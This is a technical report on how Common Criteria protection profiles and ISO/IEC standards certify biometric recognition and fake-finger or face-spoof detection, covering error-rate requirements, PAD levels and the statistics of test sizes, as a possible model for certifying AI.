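# Common Criteria certification of biometric recognition and presentation attack detection, and what it offers as a model for certifying AI

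## Common Criteria and biometric recognition: the basics

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard, with an accompanying evaluation methodology, for testing and certifying the security of IT products. An independent laboratory examines a product against written requirements, and a government body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate. Typical products are smart cards, operating systems and firewalls. Their engineers wrote out their behaviour as rules, which an evaluator can check the product against.

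Face and fingerprint recognition products fit awkwardly among the other products evaluated under Common Criteria. Nobody can write down what makes a photograph a picture of one particular person, so these products rely on learned components, whose behaviour the developer fitted to data. They also make mistakes at some rate even when nothing is broken. Governments and vendors have still written Common Criteria requirements for them, and laboratories have evaluated some of them, including detectors that reject silicone fingers and masks. This is one of the few existing cases that anyone hoping to certify AI models in the same way can learn from.

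### How an evaluation runs

Before any testing, the vendor has to define the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate will cover. The vendor describes it in a security target, a document that sets out the security claims for that product. If a government agency or an industry group has already written a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, the vendor can claim conformance to it. A PP-Module adds requirements to an existing profile. BIO-iTC is an international group of vendors, laboratories, agencies and academics. Its *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), for example, adds requirements for unlocking by eye, face, fingerprint or vein to a general profile for mobile devices.

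The laboratory then reads the security target and the design documents, checks the manuals, examines how the developer tracks versions and ships the product, runs tests, and records its verdicts in a technical report. The certification body, often a national cybersecurity agency, monitors the work and publishes a certificate with a shorter report.

Protection profiles go through the same procedure, and an early German case shows who does what. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wanted a standard set of requirements for fake-finger detectors, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company, wrote them. A recognised laboratory, SRC Security Research & Consulting, finished evaluating them on 10 December 2009. BSI certified the resulting profile, BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile based on Organisational Security Policies* (2010), on 25 February 2010, and was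 therefore both sponsor and certifier. The laboratory's technical report stayed confidential. The certificate covers only version 1.7, and a changed version needs maintenance or re-certification. By its own terms, the certificate carries no warranty and is not an endorsement. It also doesn't certify any detector, because SRC tested none at this stage and judged only whether the requirements were sound and consistent.

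Mutual recognition saves vendors from repeating certification in every country. In 2010, BSI described an arrangement, dating from May 2000, whose members accepted one another's certificates up to evaluation assurance level 4. By January 2009, 26 national bodies had signed it.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of checks. The levels run from EAL 1, the least demanding, to EAL 7, the most demanding. The number reflects how much evidence the laboratory examined and how thoroughly, not how secure the product is. A product with modest security claims at EAL 4 may protect its users less than one with ambitious claims at EAL 2.

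### What the product must do, and what the evaluator must check

A security functional requirement is a standard-form sentence specifying what the product must do, with blanks for the vendor or profile author to fill. For example, one might require a fingerprint reader to verify the user with an error rate below some figure. An assurance component is a standard-form statement of what evidence the developer supplies and what the evaluator checks. The same general text applies to a firewall and a face recogniser. The assurance families ATE_IND and AVA_VAN matter most for biometrics and are easily confused.

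ATE_IND covers the evaluator's independent tests of whether the product does what the vendor claims. The developer tests the product first, and Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) requires test plans, expected results and actual results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests on the version named in the security target. The evaluator draws on these, and tests independently wherever the developer's results suggest that an interface might not perform as specified. The evaluator tests a fingerprint reader by enrolling people and counting the reader's mistakes, and a fake-finger detector by presenting a known set of fakes.

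This scheme is slightly awkward for products that behave statistically. The methodology's example of a test result is the contents of a message buffer after a network connection, which are either right or wrong. Even a sound fingerprint matcher gets some comparisons wrong, so evaluators can confirm or refute a claim about it only by measuring its error rate over many trials. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), the first part of ISO/IEC 19989, is meant to fill gaps of this kind by adding criteria and evaluation activities specific to recognition and fake detection.

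AVA_VAN covers vulnerability analysis, the evaluator's own search for ways to defeat the product. The evaluator devises attacks using the documents and earlier test results, tries them, and judges the outcome against an attack potential, a point score for the effort an attack takes. For example, a laboratory that has already tested the standard silicone fingers might now try fingers made to a different recipe. BIO-iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview* describes a collection of fakes, compiled from published research and members' experience, for use in both the earlier tests and the vulnerability analysis.

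The 2010 German profile takes the EAL 2 package, adds a component on fixing flaws, and removes vulnerability analysis. BSI's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021) makes the same choice and states that an evaluation on this basis deliberately ignores attackers who use methods outside the predefined set. A product can therefore hold a valid certificate for fake-finger detection under either profile, although neither required the laboratory to invent a new fake finger.

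### From sensor to decision

When someone opens a door with a finger, the sensor captures a sample, usually an image. Software checks the sample's quality, prompts the user for another if it is too poor, and extracts features, which are numbers or labels that summarise the sample for comparison. The system compares these features with a template of features stored when the user enrolled, and produces a similarity score. A final step accepts the user if the score clears a threshold. BSI divides the process into these steps for both doors and computers. A phone differs slightly because its user claims no identity, so the software compares the sample with every enrolled template.

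Presentation attack detection (PAD) takes place somewhere along this path. It distinguishes genuine presentations from presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered biometric, such as a silicone finger or a mask, to interfere with the system. PAD may use the same image as the matcher or a sensor of its own, and its settings may include temperature limits or typical movement patterns. Diagrams show it as a separate subsystem, but ISO/IEC notes that products typically build it into the other subsystems. BSI's 2021 profile requires PAD to return a simple yes or no. The profile also assumes that nobody can technically bypass the capture device, so it does not cover injection attacks, in which false data enters behind the sensor.

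The profiles define all these steps by function and leave the design, including which steps are learned, to the vendor. In practice, the feature extractor in current face recognition is almost always a deep neural network, trained on large collections of faces until two pictures of the same person yield similar lists of numbers. PAD is usually a trained classifier, sometimes combined with hand-written checks. Fingerprint products vary more. The older method uses hand-written algorithms to find ridge endings and forks, and newer products use neural networks for some or all of that work. The comparison is often simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers, and the developer picks the threshold, a single number, after looking at test results.

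Enrolling a new user is different from training. Ordinarily, the system only stores one more template, and the extractor does not change. BSI's *Biometric Verification Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2008) does describe enrolment as the system having to "learn" a user, but it puts the word in quotation marks.

Two samples from the same person usually score high, and samples from different people usually score low. But a smudged finger can score low against its own template, and a stranger's finger can score high against it. Because the scores overlap, the choice of threshold *t* is a trade-off between two errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score *t* or more, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below *t*. Raising *t* can only lower the false match rate and raise the false non-match rate.

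Suppose a laboratory scores 1,000 comparisons between strangers and 1,000 comparisons of rightful users on a scale from 0 to 100. (The figures here and in the table below are invented.) With the threshold at 50, the algorithm matches 15 strangers and rejects 8 rightful users. At 60, the same algorithm matches 2 strangers and rejects 30 rightful users, and at 70 it matches no strangers and rejects 90 rightful users. BSI warns that a vendor can tune the false match rate close to zero by accepting a higher false non-match rate, so a low rate for one error means little without the rate for the other at the same threshold. PAD has the same problem, with its own threshold.

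### The error rates, with one set of counts

In the table, the threshold stays at 60 and each user can make up to three attempts per transaction. An attack instrument is the object used in a presentation attack, and instruments made in the same way form one species.

| Rate | Trials | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1,000 single comparisons between different people | 2 match | 0.2% |
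| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 1,000 single comparisons of a person with their own template | 30 do not match | 3% |
| False accept rate (FAR) | 500 complete transactions by impostors using their own fingers | 3 succeed | 0.6% |
| False reject rate (FRR) | 500 complete transactions by rightful users | 5 fail | 1% |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | 200 presentations of one species of silicone finger | PAD classes 14 as genuine | 7% |
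| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | 400 genuine presentations | PAD classes 8 as attacks | 2% |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | The same 200 silicone fingers, against the complete system | The system accepts 10 as the victim | 5% |

The first four rows differ in what counts as a trial. An impostor with three attempts at 0.2% each gets in about 0.6% of the time, since 1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.006. The same calculation does not work for rightful users, because a dry or scarred finger that fails once tends to fail again. The table therefore uses 1% for three failures in a row, rather than the roughly 0.003% (0.03³) that independent errors would give. Readers cannot compare one product's false accept rate with another's false match rate without knowing how many attempts each product allows.

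APCER and IAPAR differ because a fake must both get past PAD and match the victim. In the example, 14 silicone fingers got past PAD, but four of those were too poor a copy to match. Both rates apply to a single species because pooling species can hide a weakness. If a batch of gelatine fingers fooled the same detector in 40 of 100 presentations, pooling the two batches would give 54 errors in 300, or 18%. That figure would understate the risk from an attacker who chose gelatine.

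It is not clear how far such numbers belong in a security certificate. BSI lists APCER and BPCER among the important rates in its 2021 profile but does not follow the full metric-based procedure of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing PAD, because it considers metrics unsuitable for this kind of certification. The concern is reasonable, since a rate measured on fakes the laboratory chose does little to predict how well the system will detect those an attacker chooses.

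### Standards and profiles since 2002

Efforts to adapt Common Criteria to biometrics date back at least to 2002, when a working group issued a biometric supplement to the evaluation methodology. In August 2008 BSI followed with its profile for biometric verification, at EAL 2 with vulnerability analysis included. BSI wrote the profile for any biometric, though mostly with fingerprints in mind. It excluded enrolment and allowed the sensor to be outside the target of evaluation. In 2009, ISO/IEC 19792 set out general principles for evaluating biometric security but gave no concrete criteria. The fake-finger profile, certified in February 2010, covered only PAD.

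The next documents came a decade later. BIO-iTC began drafting its PP-Module in October 2017, made PAD optional in December 2019, and released version 1.0 on 11 May 2020. ISO/IEC 19989 followed that September in three parts, covering the framework, recognition and PAD. Germany's Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile, dated October 2021 and certified in 2022, borrowed from the ISO/IEC design and put verification and PAD into packages that a vendor can claim separately or together.

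Version 1.1 of the international module came out in September 2022, and Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security* page dates version 2.0 to 5 March 2025. Draft 2.1 followed on 7 January 2026. BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026) lists new attack potential values and annexes for testing PAD at two higher levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3, so the international group is adding the kind of testing that the German PAD profiles leave out. Comments closed on 7 February, and ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update* (2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 30 September, includes the publication of version 2.1 among the talk's topics. BIO-iTC still limits the module to unlocking a device and leaves payments and online banking to some future profile with higher assurance.

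The existence of certificates does not settle whether a learned component can be certified, because each certificate covers a whole product. The evaluating laboratory may have measured and attacked the neural network inside, or it may have spent most of its effort on the ordinary software around it. Even if a fingerprint matcher can clearly be certified, that result might not carry over to a model that writes text and code, because the matcher performs one narrow task on one kind of input.

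## How protection profiles state what a biometric component must do

An evaluator can hold a vendor only to the claims in its security target, which takes much of its wording from a protection profile. If the profile doesn't require an error rate, laboratories don't have to measure one. The profile's wording therefore largely determines whether a certificate covers the learned component or mainly the software around it.

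### Standard sentences with blanks

Common Criteria sorts its standard requirements into classes. The FIA class covers identification and authentication, for example, and the FPT class covers the protection of the product's own security functions. Neither class had anything on biometrics. ISO/IEC 19989-1 fills the gap with five new families of requirements:

- FIA_EBR, for enrolling a user
- FIA_BVR, for verifying a user who claims an identity
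- FIA_BID, for identifying a person among everyone enrolled
- FPT_PAD, for presentation attack detection
- FPT_BCP, for capturing samples with PAD in place

BSI copied the enrolment, verification and PAD families into its 2021 profile and added the suffix "-EXT" to their names, which marks them as extensions of the Common Criteria catalogue. It left identification out because the profile covers only users who claim a specific identity.

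The blanks in these requirements are either "assignments", where the author enters text or a number, or "selections", where the author picks from a list. A profile can fill some blanks, restrict others to a range, and leave the rest to the vendor.

### A limit on recognition errors

Under the German requirement for verification, FIA_BVR-EXT.1, the product must verify users by a biometric characteristic and keep two error rates at or below maximum values. The first is either the false match rate or the false accept rate, and the second is either the false non-match rate or the false reject rate. The vendor specifies the characteristic, chooses one rate from each pair and sets both maximums.

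A biometric component will inevitably make mistakes, so the profile requires the vendor to commit to an error rate. An evaluator can check that rate because the testers know who each volunteer is and can tell which answers were wrong. The requirement doesn't specify the design, so the evaluator doesn't need to explain what a neural network has learned.

The requirement's weakness is that BSI sets no maximum error rate. Its title includes the words "with high performance", but its wording would allow a vendor to enter a false accept rate of 5%. One of the profile's general objectives is for the product's error rates to meet "national and/or international criteria", but it doesn't name any. The requirement also has no blank for statistical confidence, although BSI warns that testing is expensive and that tests are often smaller than they need to be. Two products can therefore conform to the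 same profile with very different accuracy, so a buyer has to look up the figures in each security target.

The sentence's wording also lets a vendor combine the false match rate with the false reject rate, and each is usually the lower of its pair. The vendor of the invented product in the earlier table could therefore claim 0.2% and 1% without mentioning the higher rates of 0.6% and 3%.

A companion requirement, FIA_EBR-EXT.2, limits the failure-to-enrol rate, again to a value the vendor fills in. Without it, a vendor could turn away everyone with worn fingerprints at enrolment and then report low error rates for the people it enrolled. BSI counts three groups as failures to enrol: people who cannot present the characteristic at all, people whose samples are too poor, and people who do not reliably match the template they have just created.

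FIA_BVR-EXT.1 also does not require anything to happen after the decision, but ISO/IEC's stricter variants do. For instance, FIA_BVR.3 requires the product to block every other action until the user has passed verification, and FIA_BVR.4 requires it to refuse poor samples and fakes. BSI reproduces these variants but does not use them in its verification package, because the door or login behind the biometric system lies outside the target of evaluation.

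### A list of fakes without a limit

FPT_PAD-EXT.1, the German requirement for PAD, has four parts. The product must distinguish genuine presentations from attack presentations for an attack instrument that the vendor names, take specified actions when it detects an attack, take specified actions when it does not, and deliver specified information along with the result. For example, a vendor might name silicone and gelatine fingers, write that the product refuses the user and logs the event when it detects an attack, and list a time stamp as the extra information.

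None of these blanks calls for a number. A strict reading of "shall be able to distinguish" would require a product to tell fakes from fingers every time, while a loose reading would require it only to do better than chance. The requirement alone does not settle whether the invented detector in the earlier table, which missed 7% of silicone fingers, would pass. For help, the evaluator has to use BSI's separate guidance on testing PAD, which the profile makes compulsory. BSI left the number out on purpose because it considers metrics unsuitable for this kind of certification.

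The blank for the attack instrument also limits the claim. If a detector is certified for silicone and gelatine, the certificate does not cover fake fingers made of wood glue. BSI restricts its description of the attacker in the same way, assuming that the attacker focuses on "the obvious PAD attacks which are also considered during evaluation". This is circular as a description of real attackers, because it defines what they will try by what the laboratory tests. It makes sense only as a statement of what the certificate covers, and it is consistent with a profile that leaves out vulnerability analysis.

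The requirement doesn't limit false alarms either. If the vendor claims verification and PAD together, an oversensitive detector should exceed the limit on false rejects, because a real user whom PAD turns away has failed the transaction. If the vendor claims PAD alone, the word "distinguish" is the only basis for failing a detector that rejects half of all real fingers.

FIA_BVR-EXT.1 requires the vendor to commit to a figure for an open-ended population of strangers, while FPT_PAD-EXT.1 requires a commitment to a closed list with no figure. This is partly because a laboratory can recruit volunteers who roughly represent future users but has no comparable way to sample future fakes.

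### Yes/no decisions and protected thresholds

BSI requires PAD to return a yes or no, which excludes a product that returns a score for somebody else to interpret. BSI's older profile for fake finger detection had already ruled out a bare confidence value. The same rule applies to verification, where the target of evaluation must itself convert the similarity score into "accepted" or "rejected".

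BSI gives little explanation for requiring a decision instead of a score, beyond the fact that the portal behind a verification system is either open or closed. A practical reason is easy to infer, though. If the product returned a score, the installer would choose the threshold, and the laboratory would not have examined that choice. An error rate certified at one threshold would not apply at another. When the evaluated product makes the decision itself, the evaluator can count correct and incorrect decisions. The vendor may still record the score in the audit log.

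This gives attackers a reason to target the threshold itself. In the earlier example, lowering it from 60 to 50 let in more than seven times as many strangers, with no change to the code. BSI therefore treats thresholds and similar settings as security data that only administrators may change, and the product must log each use of a management function. Requirement FMT_MTD.3 also obliges the product to accept only "secure values" for the parameters that the vendor lists. A vendor who claims verification must list at least one verification parameter, and a vendor who claims PAD must list at least one PAD parameter. BSI leaves it to the vendor to work out which values are secure. If the vendor in the example had declared 60 to be the lowest secure threshold, the product would have to refuse 50 even when an administrator entered it.

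BSI requires both verification and PAD settings to be protected from tampering, and PAD settings must also be kept confidential, probably because someone who knew a detector's temperature limits could warm a fake finger to a temperature within them. BSI also allows staff to adjust PAD settings during installation, maintenance and enrolment, and to set them differently for different users. The settings in use may therefore differ from the ones the laboratory tested, as long as they stay within the range that the product accepts as secure.

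BSI's profile never mentions a learned component's weights, the numbers that training produced. Its definition of verification parameters is broad enough to include them, since it covers all the information that the process needs. An evaluator could also treat the weights as ordinary software, identified by the version number of the target of evaluation.

### What the profile assumes

An assumption is a condition that the evaluator takes as given. BSI restates each one almost word for word as a duty for whoever runs the system. The laboratory does not visit customers to check whether they fulfil these duties.

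| The profile assumes that | An evaluation therefore does not cover |
|---|---|
| lighting and other surroundings suit the sensor | accuracy in unsuitable conditions |
| nobody can technically bypass the capture device | injection attacks |
| administrators are well trained, not hostile, and follow the manual | careless or corrupt changes to the settings |
| someone supervises enrolment, or a certified system handles it | people who enrol under another person's name |
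| the surrounding computer has no malicious software, and its database and connections are secure | stolen or swapped templates |
| no usable trace stays on the sensor | attacks that reuse a print left on the glass |
| a fallback for rejected users is at least as secure as the biometric system | a weak PIN or an inattentive guard |

Some of these conditions are reasonable for the settings BSI seems to have in mind, such as a staffed entrance. The lighting condition also gives the vendor less latitude than it appears to, because the vendor has to state which environmental factors matter and what range is acceptable. Other conditions are generous, such as the assumption that administrators read the manual and understand it completely. A system that runs unattended in a customer's lobby depends on the customer for nearly everything in the right-hand column.

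The product's boundary follows the same division of labour. The product includes the capture device, any extra sensors for PAD, and the software. The surrounding system is responsible for storing templates and audit logs.

By claiming more packages, a vendor can have the product do some of the work otherwise left to its surroundings. If a product claims only verification, something else is assumed to stop fakes, and if it claims only PAD, the biometric system behind it is assumed to call on the detector and handle every other threat. A package for enrolment protection moves part of the supervisor's work into the product, which then has to refuse poor samples and fakes when a user enrols. BSI is not quite consistent about this package. It still assumes that an enrolment sample contains no information from a second person, but in a note it also expects the product to detect morphing attacks,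 in which someone creates a template that matches several people. The vendor and the laboratory would have to agree on which applies.

ISO/IEC 19989-1 also excludes resemblance between blood relatives from PAD evaluation because suitable samples are hard to collect, even though it lists this resemblance as a common weakness of biometric systems. It does the same for rare individuals whose features match those of unusually many other people. If a laboratory finds such a person while measuring error rates, it should use the finding in its vulnerability analysis, but it does not have to search for one. Excluding relatives leaves a real gap for face recognition, since many people have a sibling who looks like them.

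### The international module for unlocking devices

The PP-Module for phones and computers extends a profile for the whole device, so the target of evaluation is formally the device. The module uses "target of evaluation" for the biometric part only and calls the rest of the device its environment, but the laboratory evaluates both. BIO-iTC therefore needs no assumptions of its own, although those of the underlying device profile still apply.

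As a result, several conditions that BSI leaves to the customer become requirements for the device. It must process unencrypted biometric data only in a separate execution environment, a part of the device protected from the main operating system, and it must isolate the path from the sensor to that environment. It must not store unencrypted biometric data in readable permanent memory or send it outside the product. These requirements partly replace the German profile's assumption that nobody can bypass the sensor.

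Enrolment is unsupervised. Users must enter the device's password or another non-biometric credential before adding a face or finger, which takes the place of an official checking their identity papers. The samples must be of sufficient quality, which the vendor can measure with a published standard or its own method, whose details may stay in a confidential document. The profile sets no limit on the failure-to-enrol rate. BIO-iTC does not consider this rate relevant to security when the purpose is unlocking a device, presumably because people who cannot enrol can still type their password. But the lack of a limit reopens the loophole that the German profile closes, since turning away difficult users still lowers the error rates for everyone else.

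For verification, the module sets limits on error rates, which BSI avoids doing. The vendor's figure can be at most 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for false matches or false accepts, and at most 5% for false non-matches or false rejects. These limits are the same in BIO-iTC's version 1.1 and draft 2.1. The vendor must also state a confidence level of at least 80%. The limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so the laboratory's best estimate plus a margin for sampling error must be under the limit.

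BIO-iTC cites a few reference points to help vendors choose a value. The US standards institute NIST asks for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, which is ten times the rate the module allows. An ISO/IEC rule of thumb associates a false accept rate of 0.01% with medium assurance and 0.0001% with high assurance. Several mobile vendors have specified a false accept rate below 0.002% for fingerprints and recommended a false reject rate below 10%. These limits are stricter than the module's on accepting impostors but more lenient on rejecting the owner.

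The 0.01% ceiling applies to whichever error rate the vendor selects, so its strictness depends on that choice. If a phone stores five fingers and allows five attempts, a stranger who uses all five attempts gets 25 comparisons. With a false match rate of 0.01% and independent errors, the stranger would get in about 0.25% of the time, since 1 − 0.9999²⁵ ≈ 0.0025. The phone would conform if its vendor selected the false match rate, but a vendor who selected the false accept rate would have to keep the rate for the whole transaction to 0.01%, which is about 25 times stricter.

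### Fake detection from version 1.1 to draft 2.1

In version 1.1, from September 2022, the only threat specific to the biometric system was the casual attacker, who tries to unlock someone else's phone with their own face or finger. BIO-iTC made the PAD requirements optional, but a vendor who included them had to keep the IAPAR, the share of fakes that the complete system accepts as the victim, at or below 15%.

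Draft 2.1 has a mandatory requirement, FIA_PAD_EXT.1, in which the vendor declares two levels of PAD, one for enrolment and one for verification. The choices are "no PAD" and levels 1 to 3, and the level for verification cannot be lower than the one for enrolment. Choosing a level adds further requirements, called "selection-based" requirements, to the security target. At enrolment, the product must stop fakes from enrolling, but the draft sets no maximum error rate. At verification, the product must keep the IAPAR to at most 15% at level 1 and at most 7% at the higher levels.

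| Level | The attacker in BIO-iTC's draft | Vulnerability analysis that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| No PAD | uses their own face or finger | none |
| 1 | makes a fake from public instructions | none |
| 2 | has more specialised knowledge and prepares beforehand | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 3 | also prepares with one particular victim in mind | AVA_VAN.3 |

Levels 2 and 3 are separate modules in annexes to the draft, available only for face and fingerprint. They raise the level of vulnerability analysis for the biometric part, while the rest of the phone can stay at the level its own profile sets. They also waive most of the design evidence that the vulnerability analysis components normally require, including source code for AVA_VAN.3. BIO-iTC reasons that the evaluator attacks with better fakes, whose recipes should work regardless of the design. The waiver suits neural networks, because an evaluator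 would learn little from the source code about which masks fool them. It also means that a detector could reach the highest level even though the annex does not require anyone outside the company to examine how the vendor trained it.

Version 2.0 is a finished release, but the annexes first appeared in draft 2.1. According to Common Criteria, version 2.0 complies with the 2022 edition of the standard, and the module's revision history lists updated PAD levels among its changes. ICCC's programme entry suggests that BIO-iTC has since finished version 2.1, but the final wording may differ from the January draft. The entry also describes the level 3 work for face as planned, so the recipes that a laboratory would need to apply the annex do not seem to be ready yet.

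### One requirement filled in for a face-unlock product

Suppose a company wants to certify face unlock on an imaginary phone under draft 2.1. The verification requirement, FIA_MBV_EXT.1, leaves it these blanks:

| Blank | What the module permits | What the company writes |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | eye, face, fingerprint or vein | face |
| Rate for impostors | false match or false accept rate | false accept rate |
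| Highest value | 0.01% or lower | 0.005% |
| Confidence level | 80% or higher | 95% |
| Rate for rightful users | false non-match or false reject rate | false reject rate |
| Highest value | 5% or lower | 3% |
| Confidence level | 80% or higher | 95% |

The company now claims that its phone verifies users by face, wrongly accepts at most 0.005% of impostors' transactions and wrongly rejects at most 3% of the owner's, with both limits applying to the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A claim under the German requirement would be similar but without the ceilings or the confidence levels, and BSI would also want a figure for failures to enrol.

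Say the laboratory then estimates a false accept rate of 0.003%, with the upper end of the interval at 0.006%. The phone fails because that upper end is above the claimed 0.005%, even though the estimate is below it. If the company had claimed 0.01%, the same results would have met the limit. Vendors therefore have a reason to claim the weakest figure their customers will accept, and a certified limit may understate how accurate a product is.

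An impostor in these transactions uses their own face, so this requirement does not cover a photograph of the owner. Protection against photographs depends on the PAD level, which the company has to choose. If it selects "no PAD", the phone could meet every figure in the table and still unlock for a printed picture of the owner.

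## Measuring recognition error rates

The company in the last example claimed that its phone wrongly accepts at most 0.005% of impostors' transactions, or 1 in 20,000. If a tester handed the phone to 1,000 strangers, the phone would probably reject all of them even if the true rate were ten times higher. Checking a rate this small takes tens of thousands of trials, and few testers can recruit that many people. They therefore compare the people they have with one another many times, which affects how far anyone can trust the resulting figure.

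### Who runs the test

The recognition part of ISO/IEC 19989 requires the developer to measure the product's error rates with people using it as the manual describes. The evaluator then reviews those tests, repeats a subset of them and runs independent ones. The evaluator also decides which type of test suits the product. A technology test runs the algorithm on stored samples, a scenario test has volunteers use the product in a realistic setting, and an operational test measures a system already in service. If the product includes presentation attack detection, it must be switched on and correctly configured during all of these tests. Otherwise a vendor could measure false rejects without the detector and then ship a product whose detector rejects more legitimate users.

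BSI's 2021 profile follows the same pattern. One component of its assurance package covers the developer's tests. Another, ATE_IND.2, requires the laboratory to repeat a sample of those tests and add its own.

Evaluators check phones less thoroughly. Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022), a mandatory supporting document for version 1.1 of the international module, instructs the evaluator to rely solely on the developer's performance report for error rates, so the laboratory doesn't need to recruit many volunteers. BIO-iTC justifies this by assuming that nobody uses biometric unlocking for security-sensitive services, and by pointing out that the device limits the number of failed attempts in a row. The limit on attempts is a good reason, but the assumption is harder to accept because an unlocked phone usually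 gives access to its owner's email and often to a banking app.

Under these rules, the company's own testers would produce the 0.003% estimate in the face-unlock example, and the laboratory would read their report. Later versions of the module may divide the work differently.

The evaluator follows a fairly structured process when reading the test report. The report must identify the exact product, the thresholds and other settings, the test tools, the dates and the location. It must also give the number of people, templates and samples, the errors, and the method for calculating the confidence bound. The developer must log every interaction with the product, including practice attempts and sensor cleaning. If an item is missing, the developer must explain why, and the evaluator decides whether to accept the explanation. The evaluator then checks that the upper confidence bounds don't exceed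 the claimed error rates. The report is usually confidential, so buyers can see the claimed rates but not the evidence for them.

The evaluator tests the phone directly for some related requirements. For example, the evaluator tries to enrol a finger without entering the password, and presents deliberately poor samples to a test version of the phone to see whether it rejects them. These tests don't measure how often the phone accepts a stranger.

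### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a product has a true error rate *p*, and a tester runs *N* independent trials. The chance that none of them produces an error is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound after an error-free test is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

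*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Under the rule of three, an error-free test of *N* trials supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 3/*N*. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one error. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1% or less takes 300 error-free trials, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Statisticians also use the rule outside biometrics. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?", a 1983 article on a NIST (2015) reading list, appeared in a medical journal.

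The required number of trials depends heavily on the confidence level. The phone module accepts 80%, which lowers the 3 to about 1.6, so roughly 16,000 error-free trials would support the same claim. However, a product whose true error rate is just above the limit then has nearly a one in five chance of passing. A single error during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*N*, and the developer then needs about 47,000 trials.

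An upper bound is enough to check a claim, but it gives little idea of the actual rate. To estimate the rate, Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002) recommends the rule of 30, which the speech researcher George Doddington proposed. A tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If 3,000 independent comparisons of rightful users produce 30 false non-matches, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. For a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need around 300,000 comparisons to see 30 errors. Narrowing the margin to 10% takes at least 260 errors.

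### From people to pairs

Testers can get 30,000 impostor comparisons from a few hundred volunteers by comparing a sample from each volunteer with the templates of all the others, a procedure called cross-comparison. A few hundred people are enough because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people.

Common Criteria gives the example of a fingerprint product with a claimed false accept rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence. With 174 people, each can act as an impostor against the other 173, which makes 30,102 transactions. This total counts Anna's finger against Ben's template and Ben's finger against Anna's template as two trials. If an algorithm is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same score whichever sample is the template, the second comparison adds no information, so the developer may count each pair only once and needs more people.

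| Claim of 0.01% for the | Counting rule | People | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| false accept rate | both directions | 174 | 174 × 173 = 30,102 |
| false accept rate | each pair once | 246 | 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 |
| false match rate | both directions, five samples per person | 78 | 78 × 77 × 5 = 30,030 |

A false match claim requires a test crew less than half the size of the one for a false accept claim, because each volunteer supplies five samples that count separately. For a false accept claim, five attempts make up one transaction, and each volunteer may run only one transaction.

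Tests with the same volunteers also measure false rejects, but with far fewer trials. Each of the 174 volunteers makes one transaction, so every trial involves a different person. The product can reject up to five people and still meet a limit of 5% at 80% confidence.

### What shared people do to the bound

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but the 30,135 pairs formed from 246 people are not. Each person appears in 245 pairs, so someone whose fingerprint is easily confused with other people's might cause errors in many of those pairs.

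Dependence between pairs can greatly increase the chance that a product passes despite exceeding the claimed error limit. For example, a product might almost never confuse two people, except that 1 person in 200 has features that match 4% of strangers. About 1% of all pairs include such a person, so the overall false match rate is about 0.04%, four times the claimed limit. A crew of 246 has a 29% chance of including none of these people (0.995²⁴⁶ ≈ 0.29), and the test would then find no errors, so the report's 95% confidence would be badly wrong for this product. If the pairs were independent, a product with the same false match rate would complete the test without errors only about six times in a million.

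Attempts are strictly independent only if each person appears in just one pair. Mansfield and Wayman point out that *n* volunteers then supply only *n*/2 impostor attempts. The 246 people would make 123 pairs, and an error-free test would give an upper bound of about 2.4%, or roughly 1 in 40. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000 this way, the developer would need 60,000 people.

The right answer for a real product is somewhere in between, and depends on how strongly results are correlated between two pairs that share a person. Each of the 30,135 pairs shares a person with 488 others. If the correlation is *r*, the variance of the measured error rate is 1 + 488*r* times what it would be for independent pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by that factor gives a rough equivalent number of independent trials, which can be used in the rule of three. The correlations below are only illustrations.

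| Correlation *r* | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,135 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 20,250 | 0.015% |
| 0.02 | 2,800 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 123 | 2.4% |

The imaginary product above has a correlation of about 0.02. The maximum is 0.5, at which the test gives no more information than the 123 separate pairs.

Common Criteria allows full cross-comparison on the grounds that experts commonly consider the statistical loss acceptable. That is a good reason to make the extra comparisons, and Mansfield and Wayman also favour them because they reduce uncertainty even though they depend on one another. But it does not justify using the total in a formula for independent trials, as the Common Criteria example does. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general standard for such tests, warns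 that the rule of three and the rule of 30 overstate the confidence in biometric results. It treats the numbers these rules give as a minimum and considers the number of people more important than the number of trials. ISO/IEC has since listed this standard for revision.

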